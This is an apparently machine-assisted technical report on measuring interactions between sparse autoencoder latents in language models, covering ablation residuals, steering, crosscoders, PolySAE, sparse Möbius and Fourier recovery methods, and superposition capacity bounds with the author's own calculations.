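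The residual also limits how often the approximation can put two masks in the wrong order. Ma and colleagues take random pairs of masks and weight each pair by the squared difference between its two scores. They prove that the pairs the best approximation puts in the wrong order make up at most a fraction SAR_r of the total weight. This matters when someone wants to find the combination of latents with the largest effect but doesn't need its exact score.

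Sixteen latents can be masked in 65,536 ways. Ma and colleagues sample 384 masks per prompt, fit the approximations on 256 and measure their errors on the other 128. The first-order approximation has 17 coefficients, and the second-order one, which adds pairs, has 137. Errors in these coefficients add to the measured residual, especially for the second-order approximation. Its residual changed by about 21% when the number of fitting masks rose from 224 to 256. The first-order residual for a prompt typically varied by about 14% between fresh sets of masks.

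### How additive the active latents are

The main experiments cover 18 settings, with six tasks in each of three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B). The tasks are copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, identifying an indirect object and comparing two numbers. The score is usually the difference between the model's scores for two possible next tokens.

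Across 1,000 prompts per setting, the median first-order residual ranges from 0.015, for indirect objects in Mistral, to 0.082, for pronouns in Llama. A sum of single-feature effects therefore explains between 92% and 98% of the variance at the median prompt. Pairwise effects recover 83% of the first-order residual for factual recall in Mistral, but only 28% for comparing numbers in Gemma.

Adding pair terms improved the ranking of held-out masks in all 18 settings, raising the average rank correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.978 to 0.996. To check whether the improvement came only from having more coefficients, Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen triple terms, and the pair terms did better in every setting. But 0.978 is already high, so the sum without pair terms would be enough for many purposes.

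They also tested whether the low residuals depend on the SAE's choice of directions. For 100 prompts in each setting, they replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that have the same sum and span the same subspace. The SAE's latents had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 settings, but the size of the difference varied. In Mistral, the medians were 0.022 for the latents and 0.120 for the mixtures on verb agreement, but nearly equal (0.065 and 0.066) on comparing numbers. The average squared length of the removed vector is the same for both (own calculation), so the size of the intervention doesn't explain the differences.

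The difference may arise because the latents really combine more additively than the mixtures, or because one latent causes most of the change in the score. In the second case, the residual would be low however non-linear the model is, because a function of a single on/off variable is always additive. A mixture would spread this latent over several components, and the same non-linearity would then appear as interactions between them.

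The low medians also come from fairly late layers. In earlier layers, the first-order residual for copying, factual recall and indirect objects was between 0.11 and 0.28. It fell with depth in eight of nine comparisons, but for copying in Llama it rose from 0.20 to 0.26. The random mixtures showed a similar decline, so part of the decline is because fewer layers remain to create interactions.

An accurate reconstruction does not guarantee additive effects. Across six SAEs for one layer of Gemma-3 1B, prompts with larger residuals were more likely to have masks for which the sum of single effects predicted a change in the wrong direction. Having such masks had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.43 with the size of the residual, and of −0.11 to −0.01 with reconstruction error.

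### Steering combines latents less additively

Ma and colleagues then tested latents that they had added to the model. They took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each for a different layer, and tried 1,024 combinations. They scored each combination by the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. A sum of single effects left a residual of 0.642. Adding pairwise effects reduced the residual to 0.389 and raised the rank correlation from 0.587 to 0.779.

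Interactions are much larger here than in the ablations, but several things changed at once. The directions act at 16 layers, so the effect of one passes through layers where others act. The all-off mask is now the ordinary model, and a typical combination adds eight directions to it. Accuracy also depends on which answer scores highest, which creates interactions even when the underlying scores are additive.

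The results for single subjects, with 100 questions each, are less consistent. In five of the 14 subjects, adding pair terms increased the measured residual; in law it rose from 0.77 to 0.93. Adding terms can't increase the true residual, so these increases must come from errors in the fitted coefficients.

### The residual depends on the masks

How low the first-order residual is depends on q as well as on the model. For an AND of two latents, the residual is the level-2 share found earlier, (1 − q)/(1 + q), so the same function has a residual of 1/3 at q = 0.5 and 1/7 at q = 0.75.

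| First-order residual (own calculation) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.75 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| OR of two | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| XOR of two | 1 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Keeping more latents (a higher q) makes AND look more additive and OR look less additive. If the model has backups, a high q is therefore not a gentler test, even though each mask removes less. When either of two latents is enough, nearly all the variation at q = 0.9 comes from the rare masks that remove both.

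Ma and colleagues repeated nine of their settings at q = 0.75, and pair terms again improved the ranking in all nine, so pairs matter at both values of q. Because they reported the rankings but not the residuals, this check doesn't show whether the medians of 0.015 to 0.082 would change.

The size of each removal matters too. When Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each contribution, the first-order residual fell in eight of nine settings, as a smooth response would produce. If single effects scale with the size of the change and pair interactions with its square, halving the change cuts the ratio of pair variance to single-latent variance to about a quarter of its original value (own calculation).

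A Shapley version of the residual would be harder to interpret. The weighting that makes a first-order fit reproduce the Shapley value also makes the latents' on/off states correlated, so the Fourier terms would not be orthogonal. The drop from SAR₁ to SAR₂ would then no longer equal the share of the variance due to pairs.

### Sixteen latents on one token

Each residual describes 16 selected latents at one layer and one position in the text. Latents that are weakly active but important for the output stay fixed, as do latents at other positions. The residual also depends on how many latents are selected. In Gemma-3 1B, increasing the number from six to 20 raised the median first-order residual from 0.046 to 0.087 for comparing numbers and from 0.021 to 0.032 for copying.

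We would expect this increase because the number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of latents. Suppose all single effects are equal in size, all pair interactions are equal in size, and no interaction involves more than two latents. If masking 16 latents at q = 1/2 gives a residual of 0.05, each pair interaction is about a sixth as large as a single effect. Masking all 100 active latents would then give a residual of 0.26. If the same sizes held throughout the illustrative dictionary, pairs would account for 58% of the variance across text (own calculation).

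The real figures are probably lower, since the 16 strongest latents are unlikely to be typical of the rest. But the example shows that ablations can be nearly additive even when interactions cause most of the variation across text. Each ablation involves 120 pairs of latents, while a token in the illustrative dictionary has 4,950.

### Counting shared neurons as interactions

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (Manning-Coe et al., 2026) measures interactions without masking latents. A crosscoder is like an SAE, but it uses one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The paper's main crosscoder has 1,536 latents and reconstructs activations from TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories.

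The measure concerns the MLP layers, which consist of neurons. A neuron adds up weighted inputs and applies a non-linear function, here taken to be ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each active latent contributes to the total. At each neuron, Manning-Coe and colleagues call the latent with the largest contribution, positive or negative, the dominant one. If latent i is dominant at neuron k, its interaction with latent j is

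I_k(i,j) = ‖w_k‖ · |e_jk| / N,

where e_jk is latent j's contribution to the neuron's input, ‖w_k‖ is the length of the neuron's output weights and N is a normalizing constant.

The formula comes from an attempt to prove limits on the model's error using only the crosscoder. The proof predicts each neuron from its dominant latent, so every other input is a possible source of error. It gets a simple bound by replacing the size of ReLU's output with the size of its input. This replacement makes the measure quick to compute, but the measure then counts some additive effects as interactions.

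For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has no constant term and two latents contribute 3 and 2. The output is 5 with both, 3 with the first, 2 with the second and 0 with neither, so the effects add exactly. If the contributions are 3 and −2, the output is 1 with both, 3 with the first alone and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is −2. The measure is 2 in both cases, apart from the weights (own calculation), so a positive value doesn't show that an interaction exists. The measure is still an upper bound on the size of a pair's interaction at a ReLU neuron, because adding the smaller input always changes the output by an amount between zero and that input.

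On average, the dominant latent supplied 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. When Manning-Coe and colleagues penalized the other contributions during training, the dominant share rose to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 80% with about 20% higher reconstruction error. Keeping only the dominant latent at each neuron in the second layer preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction achieved in a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty, compared with 10% in one trained without a penalty. Like the experiment with random mixtures, this suggests that the amount of interaction depends partly on the dictionary used to describe the model.

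They compared the measure with Shapley–Taylor interaction indexes, which do use differences between outputs with and without each latent. Removing dominant or non-dominant latents gave similar results under both, and the penalty shifted the indexes from pairs to single latents, so the overestimate doesn't seem to make the measure unsuitable for this purpose. But it covers only MLP layers in small models and leaves out the interactions that attention and normalization create.

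### Product terms in the decoder

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, build interactions into the SAE itself. An ordinary decoder would represent "Starbucks" either with a latent of its own or as the sum of "star" and "coffee", which could equally describe a text that mentions both. PolySAE keeps the ordinary encoder but adds products to the decoder:

ĥ = b + Σ zᵢAᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼBᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼz_kΓᵢⱼ_k.

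The vectors Aᵢ, Bᵢⱼ and Γᵢⱼ_k are directions for single latents, pairs and triples, and the factors λ₂ and λ₃ are learned during training. A product of latents is zero unless all of them fire, as in the on/off polynomial, but here it also depends on how strongly they fire. The strength of a pair is the length of λ₂Bᵢⱼ.

This strength describes how two latents combine in the activation at one layer, whereas Ma and colleagues measure how they combine in the model's output.

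A dictionary of 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, too many for each to have its own direction. Koromilas and colleagues therefore build all the pair directions from about 64 shared components, which increases the size of the GPT-2 Small version by only 3%. The decoder can then assign a direction to two latents that have never fired together, but only by extrapolating from other pairs. In practice, it has many co-activations to learn from. With 64 active latents and 300 million training tokens, an average pair would fire together about 4,600 times and an average triple 18 times if the latents were independent. A pair in the illustrative dictionary would fire together three times in the same amount of text (own calculation).

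Koromilas and colleagues tested whether the pair terms merely reflect how often two latents fire together. For the GPT-2 version, a pair's strength had a correlation of only 0.06 with its number of co-activations. In an ordinary SAE, the covariance of two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.82 with that number.

The contrast is less informative than it looks, because covariance increases with how often two latents fire together, whereas a product's coefficient describes what happens when they do. The interaction index and the Fourier coefficient differ in a similar way, since only the Fourier coefficient includes rarity. The result rules out simple counting, but random pair terms would also have a correlation near zero, so it doesn't by itself show that the terms represent meaning.

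There is some direct evidence that they do. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of the 10,000 most active latents, 292,361 (0.6%) have a more than negligible interaction strength. If these pairs were spread evenly, about 12 would be active on a token (own calculation). Koromilas and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how well each interaction matched the two latents' combined meanings for 70,000 pairs, and 12% scored above 0.9. For triples, they give only selected examples, such as an "-ing" latent combining with "stock" and "invest" latents in financial text.

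They also report a steering experiment with 27 combined concepts. For example, adding the directions of "canada" and "oil" led GPT-2 to complete a sentence about a pipeline with "Keystone XL". Steering raised the intended word's rank in 230 of 324 prompt-concept combinations, and PolySAE did better than an ordinary SAE for 21 of the 27 concepts. The experiment shows that training with products changes the single-latent directions in a useful way. But the vector they added was the sum of two such directions, so the experiment doesn't show what the pair terms themselves would do.

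### Joining many tokens into one list

The masks of one token form a small cube, and the proof by Dinur and colleagues joins local descriptions of many small cubes into one sparse polynomial. Could ablations on many tokens be joined into one list in the same way? This comparison and the calculations that follow are this report's own.

The cubes in the proof have about twice as many dimensions as those from text, because the proof uses sets of latents with rate 2p, while a token's active latents have rate p. If we randomly mask a token's active latents, keeping each with probability q = 1/2, the resulting patterns have rate p/2, with about 50 latents on instead of 100. More generally, if latents fire independently, we get the index at firing rate qp by averaging a pair's interaction over all tokens where both latents fire and over random masks of the other active latents.

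The choice of q can therefore change what the joined list contains. The earlier pair has a Möbius coefficient of −1, but its million small triple terms bring its average interaction on ordinary tokens to about zero. The measured interaction would be about −0.5 with half masks and about −1 with nearly everything else removed. To describe ordinary text, the experimenter should leave all the other latents on, which takes four runs for each pair on each token.

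Another difference is that the local functions in the proof all approximate parts of the same function. Ablations on two tokens differ in the preceding text, the strengths of the latents and the reconstruction error, even if the same latents are on, so the measured interactions could differ without any measurement error. The proof takes the most common coefficient, which would not work for next-token scores because they can have any value. We would have to average the interactions across tokens instead, and record how much they vary.

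Checking for agreement would also be difficult. The proof compares sets that share about 141 of their 200 latents, while two random tokens share 0.01 latents on average. The experimenter would have to search about 100 million tokens to find each further example of a typical pair of latents firing together. Pairs that often fire together, such as two dense latents or the latents for two related legal terms, would be much easier to check.

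The number of runs is also large. If the experimenter masks only 16 of 100 active latents, chosen at random, a typical pair is masked together once in about four billion tokens. At 384 masks per token, that is 1.6 trillion runs. Masking all 100 latents covers each pair about once in 100 million tokens, but fitting 4,950 pair terms, 100 single terms and a constant takes at least 5,051 masks per token. The total is about 500 billion runs, or one for every pair in the dictionary. Using far fewer runs would require most of the interactions to be zero, or to follow a pattern like PolySAE's shared components.

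## Can chosen queries find interactions without testing every combination?

Chosen queries can find interactions without testing every combination if there are few interactions and their effects do not cancel. An experimenter who can choose which latents are on could find a million interacting pairs in the illustrative dictionary with tens of millions of queries, instead of the 500 billion needed to test every pair. But the known methods turn on hundreds of thousands of latents at once, which never happens when a language model processes text. If each query has only 100 latents on, covering every pair again takes about 1/p² queries, or 100 million.

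### Switching latents on instead of waiting for them

A query is an on/off pattern of latents that the experimenter chooses. To get its score, the experimenter writes the directions of the "on" latents into the activation and runs the remaining layers. Four queries are enough to measure a pair's Möbius coefficient, however rarely the two latents fire. A set of four latents needs 16 queries, whereas waiting for all four to fire together would take about 10^16 tokens.

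This solves the problem for a set chosen in advance, but testing every pair one at a time still takes 500 billion queries. Using fewer queries requires testing many pairs in each one and then working out which of them caused the result.

### Few terms in one basis, many in another

Methods of this kind assume that nearly all coefficients are zero, but whether this is true can depend on the basis. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* that an AND of d latents has a single Möbius coefficient but 2^d non-zero coefficients in the uniform Fourier basis, one for each subset of the latents. By contrast, the parity of ten latents has two non-zero Fourier coefficients and 1,023 non-zero Möbius coefficients (own calculation). The choice of basis matters much less for pairs, since the AND of two latents has only four Fourier coefficients.

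The drawback of the Möbius basis is that its functions overlap. Compressed sensing, the standard way to recover a few non-zero coefficients from a small number of random measurements, needs functions that are nearly uncorrelated. If each query switches each latent on independently with probability q, the similarity between the AND of nine latents and the AND of those nine plus a tenth is √q. Erginbas and colleagues give 0.41 as a typical upper limit for compressed sensing, so q can be at most about 0.17. But telling the two ANDs apart requires a query in which the nine latents are on and the tenth is off, and at q = 0.17 only about one query in ten million meets that condition (own calculation). A higher q would make such queries more common, but it would also make the functions more similar.

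For a single latent and a pair that contains it, the same calculation gives one useful query in seven. The argument is therefore decisive for large sets but weak for pairs.

### Group testing

Group testing began in 1943, when Robert Dorfman proposed pooling blood samples from many soldiers to test them for syphilis. If a pool is negative, one test clears everyone in it. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) connected group testing to the Möbius transform in *Learning to Understand*.

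The score for a pattern is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all sets whose members are all on. Switching off a group of latents removes every interaction that involves at least one of them, so the score drops by the total of those interactions. This is similar to testing soldiers' pooled blood samples, where one infected soldier is enough to make the pool test positive, just as one member in the group is enough to remove an interaction.

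The 2024 algorithm chooses all its queries in advance, so they can run in parallel. It combines their scores into sums, each covering a different bin of possible interactions. Some bins contain exactly one interaction with a non-zero coefficient. To find these bins, the algorithm repeats the measurement with more latents switched off. If a bin contains only one such interaction, its sum drops to zero when the interaction involves any of those latents and stays the same otherwise. An intermediate result means that the bin contains several. Once the algorithm has identified an interaction, it subtracts its coefficient from the other bins, which may leave some of them with only one interaction.

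In simulations with 1,000 variables and 100 interactions, Kang and colleagues recovered the function perfectly from about 100,000 of the 2^1000 possible patterns (own calculation from the percentage they report). But their guarantee assumes that interactions are placed at random among all permitted sets, which they acknowledge may be false for language, because words that interact strongly in pairs are likely to appear together in important triples.

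Their evidence that real models have few important coefficients comes from three models with only about 20 inputs each. For these models, a few thousand of the roughly one million Möbius coefficients reproduced almost all of the output's variation.

### One split by hand

The algorithm of Erginbas and colleagues drops the assumption of random placement. It chooses each query after seeing earlier results. Take four latents and the function

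f(x) = 3x₁x₂ + 2x₃x₄,

where the experimenter knows only that no interaction involves more than two latents.

The first query switches on all four latents and returns 5, the sum of all coefficients. The second switches off latent 1 and returns 2. This splits the interactions into two bins. The coefficients of interactions without latent 1 add up to 2, and those of interactions with latent 1 add up to 5 − 2 = 3.

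The algorithm finishes the bin without latent 1 first. With latents 1 and 3 off, the score is 0, so everything in this bin involves latent 3. The score is also 0 with latents 1 and 4 off, so everything in the bin involves latent 4 too. The only possibility is the pair {3,4}, with coefficient 2.

For the bin with latent 1, the fifth query switches off latent 2 alone and returns 2. This score includes the pair {3,4}, which belongs to the other bin. The algorithm has already found that pair's coefficient and can subtract it from the score, leaving 0. Everything in the bin therefore involves latent 2, and the interaction is {1,2}, with coefficient 3. The algorithm used five queries, while testing the empty pattern, every latent and every pair would have taken 11.

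### How many queries the search needs

Let s be the number of non-zero coefficients (not the standard deviation, as in earlier sections), and let d be the largest number of latents in any interaction. Erginbas and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds every interaction among m latents with

O(s · d · log(m/d))

queries. At each stage of the search, at most s bins have a non-zero sum, and finding the members of an interaction takes about log(m/d) splits for each member. In the illustrative dictionary, a million interacting pairs would take

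1,000,000 × 2 × log₂(500,000) ≈ 4 × 10^7

queries before constants. This is about 13,000 times fewer than the number of pairs.

No algorithm could do very much better in the worst case. Specifying a million pairs and their coefficients takes at least 38 million bits. If the coefficients are whole numbers from 1 to s, each query returns a number between 0 and s², which carries at most about 41 bits. Any algorithm therefore needs at least 930,000 queries. In general, the lower bound is Ω(s · d · log(m/d)/log s).

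The 40 million queries have to run one after another, which would be impractical for a large model. A second version of the algorithm uses O(s · d² · log m) queries but sorts all bins in parallel. For the same million pairs, it needs 80 million queries in about 80 rounds, again ignoring constant factors.

The number of queries saved depends on how many pairs interact. If 100 million do, the estimate rises to 4 billion queries. If more than about 2.6% of all pairs interact, the search takes more queries than testing each pair separately.

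### Interactions that cancel

The algorithm discards any bin whose sum is zero, so Erginbas and colleagues assume that no group of non-zero coefficients adds up to zero, although this only needs to hold for certain groups, including all the bins. The assumption holds if every coefficient is positive, and it holds with probability 1 if the coefficients are drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

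The algorithm fails on the OR of two latents, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The score is 1 with both latents on and stays 1 when latent 1 is turned off. The coefficients involving latent 1 therefore add up to zero, so the algorithm discards them and reports that the function is x₂. For XOR, the first query returns 0 and the search ends immediately.

The only 0/1 functions that satisfy the assumption are constants and single ANDs (own calculation). If either of two different ANDs can make the output 1, negative coefficients must keep it from reaching 2 when both are satisfied, and some group of coefficients then cancels. The algorithm is therefore unsuitable for 0/1 outputs such as whether a later latent fires. It is better suited to a next-token score, whose coefficients are unlikely to cancel exactly, although near-cancellation could still hide an interaction if there is any noise.

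### Queries that no token resembles

Erginbas and colleagues tested the algorithm on logic circuits with up to 3,719 components and on networks of chemical reactions in cells. Each simulated query returned the exact number of wires or reactions contained in a chosen set. Language models differ from these systems in several ways.

The first query switches on all million latents. If their directions are random and their strengths are equal, rescaling the activation to its normal length would shrink each latent's contribution to about a hundredth of its usual size. The next query might still have half a million latents on. The scores would be weak evidence of how the model processes text, as they are with uniform draws from the cube.

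Small coefficients cause a second problem. Suppose every pair has a coefficient of at least 0.000001. On a typical token, the 4,950 active pairs would add about 0.005, which is negligible. In the first query, all 500 billion pairs are active. They would add 500,000 if they all had the same sign, or typically about 0.7 if their signs were random. An interaction with a coefficient of 1 would then be hard or impossible to detect. Erginbas and colleagues leave robustness to noise as an open question.

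Sparse juntas don't avoid these problems. Dinur and colleagues' polynomial matches the function on typical patterns but need not match it elsewhere. The sum of 1,000 latents approximates their OR well on text, but when all of them are on, the sum is 1,000 and the OR is 1. Queries measure the function rather than the polynomial, and the OR has 2^1000 − 1 non-zero Möbius coefficients.

Even a successful search would return interactions on an empty background, which can differ greatly from the average interactions on real tokens.

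### Keeping only 100 latents on

An experimenter could instead limit each query to about 100 active latents, roughly the number active on a real token. Each query would then cover 4,950 pairs, so covering all 500 billion pairs would take at least 100 million queries. This calculation and those that follow are this report's own.

A simple geometric arrangement almost achieves the minimum. A 101 × 101 × 101 grid that wraps around at its edges has room for slightly more than a million latents, one at each point. Because 101 is prime, any two points lie on exactly one line, and each line has 101 points. If each query switches on the latents along one line, about 105 million queries test every pair once.

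The experimenter also needs a million queries to measure the latents one at a time. A line whose score differs from the sum of its single effects must contain an interaction. If a million pairs interact, about 1% of lines would contain an interaction, and finding the pair on each of those lines would take roughly a dozen more queries. The total is about 120 million queries, only three times the estimate for unrestricted queries. Small coefficients also do less harm, because each line has only 5,050 pairs.

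Limiting each query to 100 latents increases the number of queries much more for triples. Finding a million three-way interactions would take about 55 million unrestricted queries, ignoring constant factors, but covering all triples with 100 latents at a time takes about a trillion.

Covering every set of k latents takes at least about (m/L0)^k queries if each query switches on L0 latents. Since L0 = mp, this equals 1/p^k, which is also the average number of tokens before a given set fires together once. Choosing the inputs removes that wait for any particular set, but searching all sets takes fewer than about 1/p^k queries only if each query switches on more latents than text does.

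Chosen queries still have an advantage over reading text. The experimenter can keep everything else fixed, so one query per line may be enough where text requires dozens of co-activations. Testing all pairs from text took 7.6 billion tokens under favourable assumptions. However, a line combines latents regardless of meaning, so the activation might be a mixture that no text would produce, even though its length is normal.

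### Searching within one input

The alternative is to start from a real input and remove parts of it. For a token with 100 active latents, the pattern with all 100 on is the token itself. If 100 of the 4,950 pairs interact, the bound of Erginbas and colleagues gives about 1,100 queries, ignoring constant factors, compared with 5,051 to test every combination of at most two latents.

Methods for noisy models have mostly used the uniform Fourier basis instead. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that the 2024 Möbius algorithm fails in practice because the overlap between its functions amplifies noise. To calculate one Möbius coefficient for a set of five, we add and subtract 32 scores, and their errors accumulate. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all the masks, so errors tend to cancel.

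SPEX removes parts of one input, such as words or sentences, and can handle about 1,000 of them. It first uses masks that sort the Fourier coefficients into 256 bins, then repeats the measurements with certain parts switched between kept and removed. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched parts. When a bin has one dominant coefficient, the sequence of sign changes identifies that coefficient's set, and an error-correcting code allows SPEX to recover the set even if noise corrupts some of the signs.

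With the published settings, SPEX needs about 38,000 runs of the model for an input with 1,000 parts (own calculation), which has about 8 trillion possible sets of five parts. For long inputs, Kang and colleagues found that SPEX predicted the outputs for new masks up to 20% better than methods that score each part separately. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. SPEX can fail if the function is not sparse.

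*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold. The method fits decision trees to the scores for random masks and reads the Fourier coefficients off the trees. About 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full set on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task.

The trees work well because when a set is among the strongest interactions, the sets made by dropping one member usually are too. In tests on the same two tasks, this was true of more than 80% of these smaller sets on average. Butler and colleagues conclude that interactions are often hierarchical. In their simulations, the trees do worse on sparse functions without this structure.

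Part of the hierarchy may come from the basis. Under uniform masks, an AND of five parts has coefficients of equal size on all 32 subsets, so it would score 100% on this measure even though no smaller group has any effect by itself (own calculation). With masks that rarely keep a part, nearly all the weight would be on the full set, and the apparent hierarchy would disappear.

Neither paper masks SAE latents, and the closest experiment is on attention heads, which move information between tokens. Butler and colleagues switched off heads in three layers at a time in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured accuracy on history questions. Accuracy stayed higher when they considered interactions in choosing heads than when they scored each head separately. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for a larger share of the variation in later layers.

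With 100 active latents, the settings used in the *ProxySPEX* experiments would give about 1,300 to 5,300 masks (own calculation). This saves few runs if we want only pairs, but many if we want sets of five, of which there are 75 million. However, each search applies to only one token. Even at 1,300 masks per token, covering each pair in the dictionary about once would take 130 billion runs.

### How many interactions a network can compute

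The length of the list also depends on how much a network can compute. In principle, a few neurons can compute many ANDs when inputs are sparse. The simplest method uses one neuron for each pair, which outputs 1 only if both latents are on. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a method that uses fewer neurons. Each neuron receives a random subset of the latents and responds when at least two of them are on. We estimate the AND of a pair by averaging the neurons that receive both latents. Other active latents change the outputs of some of these neurons, but if few latents are active, the average is still close to the right answer.

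They prove that one layer with about √m neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, can represent all pairwise ANDs in this way, even if the inputs are themselves in superposition. For a million latents, √m is 1,000, but the ignored factors are enormous. In the simplest version of the proof, where inputs are not in superposition, the width is proportional to log⁸ m, which is more than a billion (own calculation). The theorem describes how the required width grows with m, but does not give a usable size for a real layer. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies a toy model of the same problem, also assumes that far fewer inputs are active than there are neurons, so that the model can reuse its weights for unrelated calculations.

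Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide network with random weights represents all pairwise ANDs. Being able to read an AND from a layer is therefore weak evidence that later layers use it. Every pair in the dictionary could be readable even if far fewer interactions affect the output.

A network that has to compute a particular list of ANDs faces a firmer limit. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing M chosen features, such as ANDs of pairs, takes at least on the order of M log M bits of parameters and √(M log M) neurons. The parameters have to specify which pairs the network computes, and fewer bits could not distinguish all the possible lists. A network with n neurons can therefore compute at most O(n²/log n) such features. For 10,000 neurons, this is about 7.5 million, ignoring constant factors (own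 calculation).

| Interacting pairs | Share of all pairs | Unrestricted queries | Neurons to compute each pair separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0002% | 38 million | 4,500 |
| 100 million | 0.02% | 3.8 billion | 52,000 |
| 10 billion | 2% | 380 billion | 580,000 |

The last two columns are own calculations from the bounds of Erginbas and colleagues and of Adler and Shavit, leaving out the unknown constants.

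Adler and Shavit also describe a network whose size comes close to their lower limit, but it assumes that only a few inputs are active at once. With v active inputs, its size grows by a factor of at least v · 2^v, which is more than 10^32 for 100 active latents. The lower limit still applies, so a layer with tens of thousands of neurons can't compute 500 billion independently chosen ANDs.

But a score can have 500 billion non-zero pair coefficients without computing any pair separately. If each latent has a non-zero weight wᵢ, the square of the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + w_m x_m has a coefficient of 2wᵢwⱼ for every pair, so a million weights determine all the coefficients. Group testing would not save any tests here because no coefficient is zero, and the weights would be a far shorter description than any list of interactions.
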